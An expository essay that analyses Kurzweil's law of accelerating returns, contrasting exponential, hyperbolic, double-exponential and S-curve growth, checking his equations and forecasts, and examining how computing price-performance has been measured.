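# Long-run exponential growth in technology and the futures predicted from it

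## Exponential growth and the curves it is mistaken for

Many technologies, computing most of all, have improved exponentially for decades, by a roughly steady percentage each year. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who wrote books on the subject from 1990 to 2024, argues that this growth will continue long enough to change what human beings are. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his two best-known forecasts: by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil calls the 2045 event the Singularity, a word that other authors define differently.

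The idea is older than Kurzweil's books. In 1938 the designer Buckminster Fuller coined the word "ephemeralization" for the trend toward doing more with less. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalls a conversation with his colleague about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and its apparent approach to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam doesn't say who chose those words. Kurzweil attributes them to von Neumann, and in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) takes them to mean that progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only that it accelerates. Accelerating curves can lead to very different futures, since some eventually level off and others reach infinity on a calculable date.

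### Doubling times and logarithmic plots

A quantity grows exponentially when every equal period multiplies it by the same factor. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, its size after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

In exponential growth, the doubling time T is constant and is approximately 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth. In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) estimated that the computing literature was growing by about 15 percent a year, which means it was doubling roughly every five years.

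In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) illustrates the formula with an old story. The emperor of China offers the inventor of chess a reward, and the inventor asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and double the previous number on each square after that. The first n squares together hold 2^n − 1 grains. Half the board holds about 4.3 billion grains, the crop of one large field. The whole board holds about 18 million trillion, and Kurzweil estimates that growing them at ten grains per square inch would take fields covering twice the Earth's surface, oceans included.

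Each square also holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. Gray similarly concluded that if storage capacity doubles every 18 months, the computing industry will build as much new storage in the next 18 months as in all of history so far.

Numbers that span such a wide range are hard to read on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic plot, the values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced along the vertical axis. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives log x = log x₀ + (t/T) · log 2, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. The line bends upward where the doubling time is shrinking and downward where it is lengthening.

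Moore's law is the most familiar straight line of this sort. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated that the cost per component was lowest with 50 components on a chip. He observed that this number had been rising by about a factor of two per year and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*). Over twenty years, that revision reduces the predicted growth from a factor of about a million to a factor of about a thousand. The name now usually refers to the two-year version for transistors, though people also use it loosely for any steady exponential improvement.

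Wright's law relates a technology's cost to how much of it has been produced, rather than to time as Moore's law does. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright pointed out that aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* gives the rule: cost is proportional to 1/n^b, where n is the number built so far and b is a constant. Each doubling of n cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is one fifth if b = 0.32. If cumulative production grows exponentially, cost under Wright's law falls exponentially over time, and the two laws fit the same record equally well. Only a change in the growth rate of production can distinguish them. If production slows, costs should fall more slowly under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law.

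### Slower and faster than exponential

One equation sorts several of the alternatives. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the growth rule

X′ = g · X^φ

where X is the size of the growing thing, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly present size feeds further growth. With φ = 1 the speed is proportional to the size, and growth is exponential. With φ = 0 size makes no difference, and growth is linear: x(t) = x₀ + g·t.

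Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a short period, and Kurzweil blames most bad long-range forecasts on this. The table compares a quantity that doubles every ten years with the straight line a forecaster would draw after watching it for one year.

| Years | Linear: 1 + 0.0718t | Exponential: 2^(t/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
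| 50 | 4.59 | 32 |
| 100 | 8.18 | 1,024 |

The straight line is 14 percent too low after a decade, an error a planner could tolerate, but it is too low by a factor of 125 after a century.

When φ is above 1, growth is faster than exponential. With φ = 2 the result is a hyperbola, x(t) = C/(T − t), where T is now a fixed date and C is a constant. For example, 100/(100 − t) starts at 1 and at first grows by one percent per unit of time. The last column shows an exponential with the same start.

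| t | Hyperbolic: 100/(100 − t) | Time taken by the latest doubling | Exponential: e^(0.01t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2 | 50 | 1.65 |
| 75 | 4 | 25 | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 2.40 |
| 93.75 | 16 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| 100 | infinite | – | 2.72 |

Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 100. At t = 101 the formula gives −100, which is meaningless for a population or a stock of knowledge. Mathematicians call the date at which such a formula gives infinity a singularity, and an exponential has no such date.

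Human population growth once looked hyperbolic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and the formula required a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

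The argument behind the curve was that bacteria with unlimited food double at a fixed interval, but people have the advantage that they can think, as the mathematician Hart (2026) puts it in *News just in*. Sandberg describes a later economic model with the same logic, in which more people make more inventions, more inventions support more people, and population then grows at a rate proportional to its square (φ = 2).

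The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993, though Sandberg dates the departure from the curve to 1970. The dates may differ because growth rates can leave a curve well before totals visibly do. World population has since passed 8 billion, and the doubling time has lengthened. Cohen said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

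Double exponential growth lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. The logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, as in x(t) = 2^(2^t).

| t | Exponent: 2^t | Double exponential: 2^(2^t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 18 million trillion |

Double-exponential growth fills the emperor's board in six steps but remains finite at every date. Sandberg reports calculations by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which growth at a speed of (1 + log X) · X produces such a curve, but a small change, squaring the logarithm, makes X reach infinity at a definite time. Historical data are far too rough to distinguish between the two.

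The data may even be too rough to identify a double exponential. Kurzweil says that technology often follows one, and cites the shrinking doubling time of computer performance per dollar. Gray described a similar record as three ordinary exponentials in succession, each steeper than the last. On a logarithmic plot, a double exponential bends smoothly upward and Gray's series forms three straight segments, but the two look much alike when the points are scattered.

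### Why an exponential has no knee

*The Singularity Is Near* placed its readers near the "knee of the curve", which *The Six Epochs* defines as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. The chapter marks the knee on a linear chart, where the corner is easy to see, but that corner is an artifact of the chart's scale rather than a property of the trend.

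On a linear chart scaled to its latest value, a quantity that doubles every two years stays near the bottom until it reaches perhaps a tenth of the chart's height. That happens 3.3 doublings, or a little under seven years, before the chart ends, whichever year that is.

| Last year on the chart | Year in which the curve passes a tenth of the height |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 1978 |
| 2005 | 1998 |
| 2025 | 2018 |

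For an exponential with doubling time T, 2^((t+s)/T) = 2^(s/T) · 2^(t/T), so moving s years along the curve has the same effect as multiplying the vertical scale by a constant. Every stretch of the curve therefore has the same shape as any other of equal length. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, makes the point with a logarithmic plot, on which the curve is a straight line with no corner. The writer Kevin Kelly concluded in an essay on The Technium that the moment when exponential growth seems to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now".

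Kelly also objected to one of Kurzweil's charts, which plots major events in evolution and technology with logarithmic scales on both axes and time counted back from the present. A straight line on such a chart represents a different curve from an exponential, and it runs out at time zero, which the chart's maker has set to the present. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that extending such a line is invalid and said that the chart was only meant to show acceleration.

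Kurzweil conceded that an exponential curve has no knee mathematically, but he defended the idea because a smooth curve can still cross a threshold that matters to people. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the Internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and everyone noticed, though the two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot.

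This is a fair answer, but it requires the forecaster to provide separate evidence of where the threshold lies, because the threshold is a fact about society or the task. Kurzweil's own illustrations show this. In one of them, lily pads double every few days, and they cover less than one percent of a lake only seven doublings before they cover all of it. That last month is critical because of the size of the lake. Kurzweil also noted in 2001 that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, which put them at the start of the second half of the chessboard. That halfway point comes from the chessboard's 64 squares, and nobody knows the equivalent number for computing.

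### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Lakes fill up, and so do most things that grow by feeding on their own size. The standard description is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint, and α the steepness. Growth is proportional both to the current amount and to the amount left before the ceiling, so it is slow at either end and fastest in the middle. Modis compares an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at t = 50 to the exponential it resembles early on.

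| t | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| 40 | 26.9 | 36.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 70 | 88 | 739 |

Modis judges that nobody could confuse an exponential with an S-curve once the gap between them reaches 15 percent, which happens when the S-curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling. Before then, the data contain very little information about the ceiling. This is illustrated by the two S-curves below, which have the same beginning. Both follow M/(1 + M · 2^(−t)), where M is the ceiling, and both at first double in every period.

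| t | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 205 | 256 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 993 | 31,775 |
| 20 | 1,023 | 524,288 |

At t = 6 the curves differ by 6 percent, which ordinary measurement error could hide. The lower curve still has a 17-fold rise to come, and the upper curve a 16,000-fold rise. By the time the gap is clear, the lower curve is close to its midpoint at t = 10.

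Real data can stay ambiguous between an exponential and an S-curve for longer, because an analyst who fits an exponential can adjust its growth rate to suit the data. Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does. By 1951, the total had reached around 20 percent of the S-curve's fitted ceiling.

Modis nevertheless concludes from such cases that by the time a trend seriously affects society, it has usually reached 7 to 13 percent of its ceiling, so only about a tenfold rise remains. For oil and world population, he could estimate the ceiling from growth that had already slowed. For transistors per chip, he required the fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s, so the modest growth that remained was partly a result of that assumption. Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends eventually become S-curves but expects this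 to happen only after the Singularity. The early part of a curve cannot support that expectation either. An estimate of the ceiling needs other evidence, such as the physics of the device, the cost of the next improvement or the number of people who will pay for it.

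## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, premise by premise

Kurzweil expects growth to outlast any single S-curve because of a theory about how technology develops. Kurzweil named it the law of accelerating returns and set it out in the 2001 essay of that title. Without its charts and forecasts, the argument has five steps:

1. Technology is an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution, and evolutionary processes speed up.
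2. The products of each stage help to make the products of the next.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, which speed up its progress further.
4. Each paradigm, meaning one method of doing a job, follows an S-curve, and a new paradigm takes over when the old one nears its limit.
5. Overall growth therefore continues, exponentially or faster, through the twenty-first century.

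According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil treats the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. A proof would need all five steps to hold at known speeds.

### Whether evolution speeds up

Kurzweil supports the first step with a timeline. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve. New body plans took tens of millions of years to emerge in the Cambrian explosion, an early burst of animal evolution, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, a major innovation around the year 1000 took a century or two, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, attributes the speed-up to "indirection", meaning that evolution created humans, and humans created technology, which now helps them create more technology.

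This timeline follows only the line of descent that leads to people and their machines. Natural selection favours whatever survives in the present environment, which does not require change to speed up. A species that suits a stable environment can stay much the same for millions of years. Sandberg points out that we have more records of recent times and that events close to us seem more dramatic. A list of turning points will therefore cluster near the present even if the underlying pace is steady. The trend in such lists is also open to dispute. Modis fitted an S-curve to one of them, and Kurzweil replotted the same data and found a rate of change that doubles every decade.

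Economic history offers firmer evidence than a list of milestones. Sandberg describes how the economist Robin Hanson examined estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that three exponential modes fit them well. The modes appear to correspond to the hunting, farming and industrial eras. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first era, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. The growth rate was roughly constant within each era and rose more than a hundredfold from one era to the next. If Hanson is right, human history did speed up, but in two jumps. People in the industrial era should then expect a steady growth rate until another jump comes, and two jumps are too few to establish a law about when that will be.

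Kurzweil could reply that the law concerns something more fundamental than events or output. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary collection of essays, says that evolution increases "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose, such as survival in biology. Order differs from complexity, since a simpler scientific theory can fit its purpose better than a complicated one. Evolution can increase order without breaking the second law of thermodynamics because it takes place in an open system, and the law rules out a decrease in disorder only in a closed one.

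The critic Rothstein (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, found this part of Kurzweil's thinking more startling than the predictions about machines, because it makes the pace of change independent of any particular invention, but added the condition that somebody can formalize it. Kurzweil gives no unit of order, so nobody can check whether order has grown exponentially. The idea is also too easy to reconcile with contrary evidence. Kurzweil writes that even the asteroids that struck the Earth deepened the order created by evolution, which leaves it unclear what would count as a loss of order.

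The "Law of Acceleration" that the American historian Henry Adams proposed in 1904 shows the danger of generalizing from one growing quantity. According to Fisher and Severini (2025) in *Making AI Inevitable*, Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, extended the pattern to technology and then to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They note that Kurzweil extends his own law into the past as well, back to the beginning of the universe, and calls the Singularity our destiny.

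Kurzweil denies that the forecasts depend on destiny. In his 2001 essay, he describes talk of destiny as an observation about the end result and names economic competition as the main force behind technology. He argues that companies build slightly more intelligent machines because customers pay more for them, and that stopping this would mean repealing capitalism. This argument is more ordinary and stronger, and it doesn't need biology. But it loses the guarantee that a law of evolution was supposed to provide, because competition rewards only improvements that engineers are able to make.

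### Tools that help to make better tools

Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Their successors design chips on workstations that work out many of the details. Few people would dispute that technology helps to make technology, but this kind of feedback is compatible with several growth curves. In the growth rule X′ = g · X^φ, any φ above 0 means that existing knowledge speeds up the search for more, and exponential growth requires a φ of exactly 1. With φ = ½ and a start at 1, the solution is

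x(t) = (1 + gt/2)²

which reaches 4, 9, 16 and 25 at equal intervals. Knowledge feeds on itself the whole time, yet each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The usual reason for expecting a φ below 1 is that people make the easy discoveries first. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which says that the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the investment. Exponentially growing budgets then produce major findings only at a constant rate. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Kling, quotes a 2011 article in which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves called this problem the "complexity brake". They argued that scientists need more specialized knowledge the deeper they go into natural systems, and they expected the brake to be especially strong in the study of the brain.

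Kurzweil argues that the brain's design is simpler than the finished organ. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that compression would reduce it to 23 million. The genome sets up a process that wires the brain partly at random, and experience then shapes much of the wiring.

Slow progress in brain science has not stopped AI developers. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the research group AI Impacts' summary of the article, lists three possible sources of human-level software: a detailed understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or something equivalent created from scratch. Developers built the leading AI systems by training large networks on data, long before neuroscientists could explain the brain in detail. AI may still become harder to improve as it advances.

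The writer Ramez Naam tried to put numbers on that possibility in a calculation quoted by the essayist Gwern. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The figure follows if a designer with an intelligence of 1 can design a mind of at most 1, because a designer with an intelligence of 2 can then reach only √2, or about 70 percent of 2. But the human team in the example built a mind twice as intelligent as itself. If we set the scale by that result, a mind of intelligence I can build one of 2√I, and the sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on toward a ceiling of 4, with each machine more intelligent than its maker but by a smaller margin each time.

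Kurzweil responds to such arguments by pointing out that innovations multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better processor layout each raise a computer's speed by some factor, and the two factors multiply. The same percentage improvement therefore adds more speed to a fast machine than to a slow one, but that doesn't mean the next improvement is easier to find. Growth stays exponential only if better tools and more researchers make up for the rising difficulty, and whether they do can vary by technology.

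### More money and new paradigms

Kurzweil's evidence that success attracts resources comes largely from the 1990s. High-tech venture capital deals in the United States rose from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999, during the dot-com boom, which Kurzweil insists was not a bubble. Investment of this kind can fall as fast as it rises. Even without a crash, spending on a technology can grow faster than the economy only until it reaches the largest share of the economy that people are willing to give it.

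Kurzweil holds that technology makes the economy itself grow exponentially, with recessions as a weak cycle on top of the trend. If so, spending on computers could keep rising after its share of the economy stopped growing, though more slowly than during the boom.

Of the theory's premises, the claim about paradigms addresses S-curves most directly. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each new paradigm took over as its predecessor ran out of room for improvement. Kurzweil argues that replacements tend to arrive on time because investors fund alternatives as a method matures, so the successor is usually in use in some niche before it is needed. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and maintain the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had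 a strong market in portable radios.

Five paradigms provide only four successions, and past successions do not guarantee that another suitable device is physically possible. Kurzweil accepted much of this in his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, writing that extrapolating a trend is valid only if successor paradigms are available and will not saturate in turn. With that condition, the law can no longer be used to show that a successor exists, so researchers have to investigate that separately for each technology.

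The LessWrong *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* complains that Kurzweil picked favourable examples and left out plenty of technologies that violate the law. A commenter objected that the complaint is of little use without naming them. Kurzweil had already given an example in a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, where he wrote that transportation was "resting at the top of an S-curve". He explained that communication now serves many of the purposes of travel, and that the processing and movement of information is what grows exponentially.

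This restriction weakens the argument from evolution. The 2001 essay states that the law applies to all of technology, and vehicles evolved through trial, selection and better tools just as computers did. If vehicles levelled off and computers did not, something other than evolution must explain the difference. One possible explanation is that engineers can represent a bit with less and less material, while a vehicle must remain large enough to carry a passenger.

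### Rabbits in Australia

Kurzweil's essay addresses the most familiar objection to long-run exponential growth, which is that resources run out. When a species reaches a new habitat, as rabbits did in Australia, it multiplies exponentially until food and space become scarce. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is its own growing order, since each stage provides more powerful tools for the next. The other is the chaos of its surroundings, which provides new options through mutations and changing environments in biology, and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology.

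The reply holds for ideas, because engineers don't use up a design by copying it, and a larger stock of designs gives them more to combine. But the rabbits ran out of grass, and the counterparts of grass in computing are energy, materials, factories and customers' money. Kurzweil concedes that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he expects this limit to matter within a couple of centuries, not in the present one. The forecast for this century therefore depends on an estimate of how far away the limit is. The supply of ideas may also be limited. Sandberg notes that if the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and knowledge follows an S-curve too.

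The historian Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, prefers the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms, and the number of splitting atoms keeps doubling until the reaction uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. The second ending, which the rabbit example lacks, shows that a growing process can destroy the conditions it needs while plenty of fuel remains.

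Allen also objected more generally that trends of this kind are not physical laws and "work until they don't". Al Fin (2011), a blogger sympathetic to Allen, quotes Kurzweil's response, which compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas as a whole very accurately. Kurzweil argues that the fate of one company or project is similarly unpredictable but the overall trend is not. The comparison explains how a smooth trend could come out of chaotic competition, but it gives less reason to trust the trend in new conditions. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules and repeat their experiments, whereas nobody can rerun the history of computing.

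### The model and its solution

Kurzweil also put the argument into equations. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a fixed sum of money, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. The model starts from two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Computers improve in proportion to knowledge, and better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size. The solution is the exponential W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. The assumption of exact proportionality makes this the case φ = 1. The equations restate the claim that feedback produces exponential growth, so they are not separate evidence for it.

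Kurzweil wanted something faster, because his data showed the doubling time of computer power per dollar falling from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by its end. He therefore added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially:

N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

To solve this, divide both sides by W. The left side becomes the rate of change of ln W, the natural logarithm of W, and adding up that rate from time 0 to time t gives

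ln(W/W₀) = (c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · (e^(c₄t) − 1)

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The logarithm of W contains an exponential, so W is a double exponential, as Kurzweil said. The solution printed in the 2001 essay is a different curve. In simplified form it reads

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the two factors of t combine into t², and the expression is a constant times exp(C · t²). Its percentage growth rate rises by the same amount every year, rather than by the same factor as in a double exponential. Sandberg's review reproduces the t² formula and also calls it a double exponential, without comment.

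The table shows how many times W has doubled on each curve, with constants chosen so that every curve completes its first doubling in the first period.

| Periods | Exponential: t | Printed in 2001: t² | Double exponential: 2^t − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 31 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 63 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 255 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,023 |

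The last two columns stay close for about four periods, and a forecaster with rough data could easily confuse them. By the tenth period, the t² curve has multiplied W by about 10^30 and the double exponential by about 10^308. The mistake probably did little harm to the essay's forecasts, because the formula Kurzweil fitted to actual computers is a true double exponential.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, corrects the solution. It also fixes a smaller error by adding an initial stock of knowledge, W₀. The 2001 version counts only knowledge accumulated since time 0, so strictly W starts at zero and stays there.

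Neither version tests the equations' explanation for the falling doubling time. In the model, the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, which is proportional to spending. If the doubling time fell from three years to one, the growth rate tripled, so spending on computation should have tripled too. Kurzweil's appendix puts that spending at about a trillion dollars a year, and a third of that is impossibly high for the era of mechanical calculators. If spending had risen a thousandfold, the doubling time in the model would have fallen from three years to about a day. Spending must have had a far weaker effect on progress than the equations imply, as one would expect if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

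The equations also leave out a feedback that the argument describes. Kurzweil says that more effective computers attract more spending, but in the model, spending (N) grows on a fixed schedule regardless of W. Sandberg questions this choice and notes that if W had any positive effect on N, the solution would reach infinity at a finite date.

In the appendix Kurzweil rejects such a result, since infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The appendix then reaches a double exponential by a second route, one that does not involve spending:

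dW/dt = W + W · ln W

This is the growth rule that Hans Moravec had explored. Kurzweil justifies the additional term with a network effect. If the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but less than twice as valuable. He estimates the value to each user as log n for a network of n users, which makes the total value n · log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, had proposed n², and putting W² into the growth rule would again make W infinite at a finite date. The printed solution, W = exp(e^t), is slightly off. For a start at 1, the equation gives exp(e^t − 1), which differs only by a constant factor.

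A larger gap in the argument is that the value people get from using the Internet is not obviously a measure of how fast engineers learn to build computers, and Kurzweil gives no data connecting the two.

The second level of exponential growth matters less to Kurzweil's timetable than the emphasis on it suggests. The 2001 essay calculates how much later brain-level computing would arrive if the brain were more complicated than Kurzweil assumed. The delay would be 9 years if he were off by a factor of a thousand, 17 years for a million and 24 years for a billion. With a plain exponential that doubled every year, the delays would be about 10, 20 and 30 years. The delays are short mainly because of the one-year doubling time, which is a claim about the record of computing and does not depend on either derivation.

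### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's best-known forecast is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". Kurzweil derives it from the claim that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The essay doesn't show how the decades add up to this total, which depends on the rate assigned to each one.

| Rate used for each decade | Calculation | Years of progress |
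|---|---|---|
| Rate at its start | 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) | 10,230 |
| Rate rising continuously | (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) | about 14,800 |
| Rate at its end | 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) | 20,460 |

Kurzweil's figure matches the last row, which applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The essay's claim that a century of progress will take only 25 years relies on the same method. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to exactly 100 years of progress. If the rate rose continuously, 25 years would produce about 67 years of progress, and a century's worth would take about 30 years.

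These corrections are small and don't change the comparison between centuries. If the rate doubles every decade, each century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the one before, in every row of the table. Kurzweil's figures for the twentieth century are less consistent. The 2001 essay equates the century's progress to 25 years at the rate of 2000, and the 2020 collection gives 25 years in one essay and 20 in another. Steady doubling gives 20 years by the end-of-decade method and about 14 by the continuous one.

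*The Singularity Is Near* restates the forecast in a passage Bess quotes, saying that the world would repeat the twentieth century's progress, equivalent to twenty years at the 2000 rate, in 14 years and then again in 7. Bess continued the halving, to 3.5 years, then 1.75, and found that by the fifteenth step, about 27 years on, a century of change would fit into eight hours. Bess rightly calls this absurd, but it doesn't follow from a rate of progress that doubles every decade. At that rate, the successive steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes about eleven months, ending in the mid-2040s. The total of Bess's steps approaches 28 years but never reaches it, so his sequence belongs to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Kurzweil's wording is easy to misread this way because the first two steps look like the start of a halving.

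The meaning of a "year of progress" is much less clear. Kurzweil equates the rate of progress with the rate of paradigm shifts and says that the time a shift takes is halving every decade. He wrote that around 2000 a major shift, such as the mobile phone or the Web, took a few years to spread. If it took three years then, ten more halvings would cut that to about one day by 2100. Kurzweil would not find this absurd, because he expects people to have merged by then with machines that think far faster than we do. But this means the late-century part of his estimate depends on that merger, so it cannot be used as evidence that the merger will happen.

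Kurzweil's timeline does not show such a rapid pace in the past either. In it, a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years around 2000, so the time halved about five or six times in ten centuries, whereas the forecast requires ten halvings in one century. Kurzweil adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which could reconcile the two figures, but the ten-year doubling then depends on a short recent period and on a judgement about which inventions count as paradigm shifts.

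Even where the quantity is well defined, the amount of progress depends on the unit. Kurzweil writes that computing took ninety years to reach its first million instructions per second per thousand dollars, and that by 2001 it was adding that much every day. By this measure, progress had become about 33,000 times faster. Measured in doublings, it had become three times faster, going from one doubling every three years early in the twentieth century to one every year at the end. Similarly, a quantity that doubles every decade gains 1,023 times its original size in the first hundred years, but it doubles ten times in that century and in every later one. Both measures are correct, but they don't establish which one tracks the changes people would notice in their lives.

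## What a century of computing records shows

Kurzweil's timetable depends more on computing than on any list of inventions. He tracks price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, which has a clearer unit than a "year of progress". Researchers can trace it back to the nineteenth century, but the machines, the tasks and even the meaning of a calculation have changed since then.

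### What counts as a calculation per dollar

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices, from hand arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1, roughly that of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Before the Second World War nearly all commercial machines could only add, so he compared them mainly by how long they took to do an addition. For computers up to about 1975 he used a formula that combines memory, word length and the time spent on calculation, input and output. For later ones he used benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of standard programs.

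Errors could build up in a chain of measures like this one. To check, a colleague timed 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation by these timings, and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index.

That check covers only arithmetic. By 2000, a standard benchmark included chess, face recognition and particle physics, which nobody could have run on an adding machine. Nordhaus argues that the true gain is therefore larger than the measured one. Growth rates also differ between benchmarks. For the same 30 computers, tested over 11 months in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar rose 24 percent a year on one benchmark and 38 percent on another.

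Performance per dollar also depends on which price is used. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809, so using the chip's price nearly quadruples the result. The choice of date matters too. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, notes that a chart could place the 16-kilobit memory chip in 1976, when it became available, or in 1983, when shipments suggest that it was cheapest to make.

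For recent chips, precision matters more than any of this. A processor can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and calculations with fewer bits need less circuitry. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding, so designers added circuits that multiply whole blocks of low-precision numbers. The table gives the top speeds of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for $1,600.

| Type of calculation | Trillions per second | Per second per $1,000 |
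|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general circuits | 83 | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit, block circuits | 330 | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| 8-bit, block circuits | 661 | 4.1 × 10^14 |
| 8-bit, block circuits, skipping zeros | 1,321 | 8.3 × 10^14 |

The figure in the last row applies only if half of the numbers are zeros in a set pattern. It is sixteen times the figure in the first row, or four doublings, for the same card at the same price.

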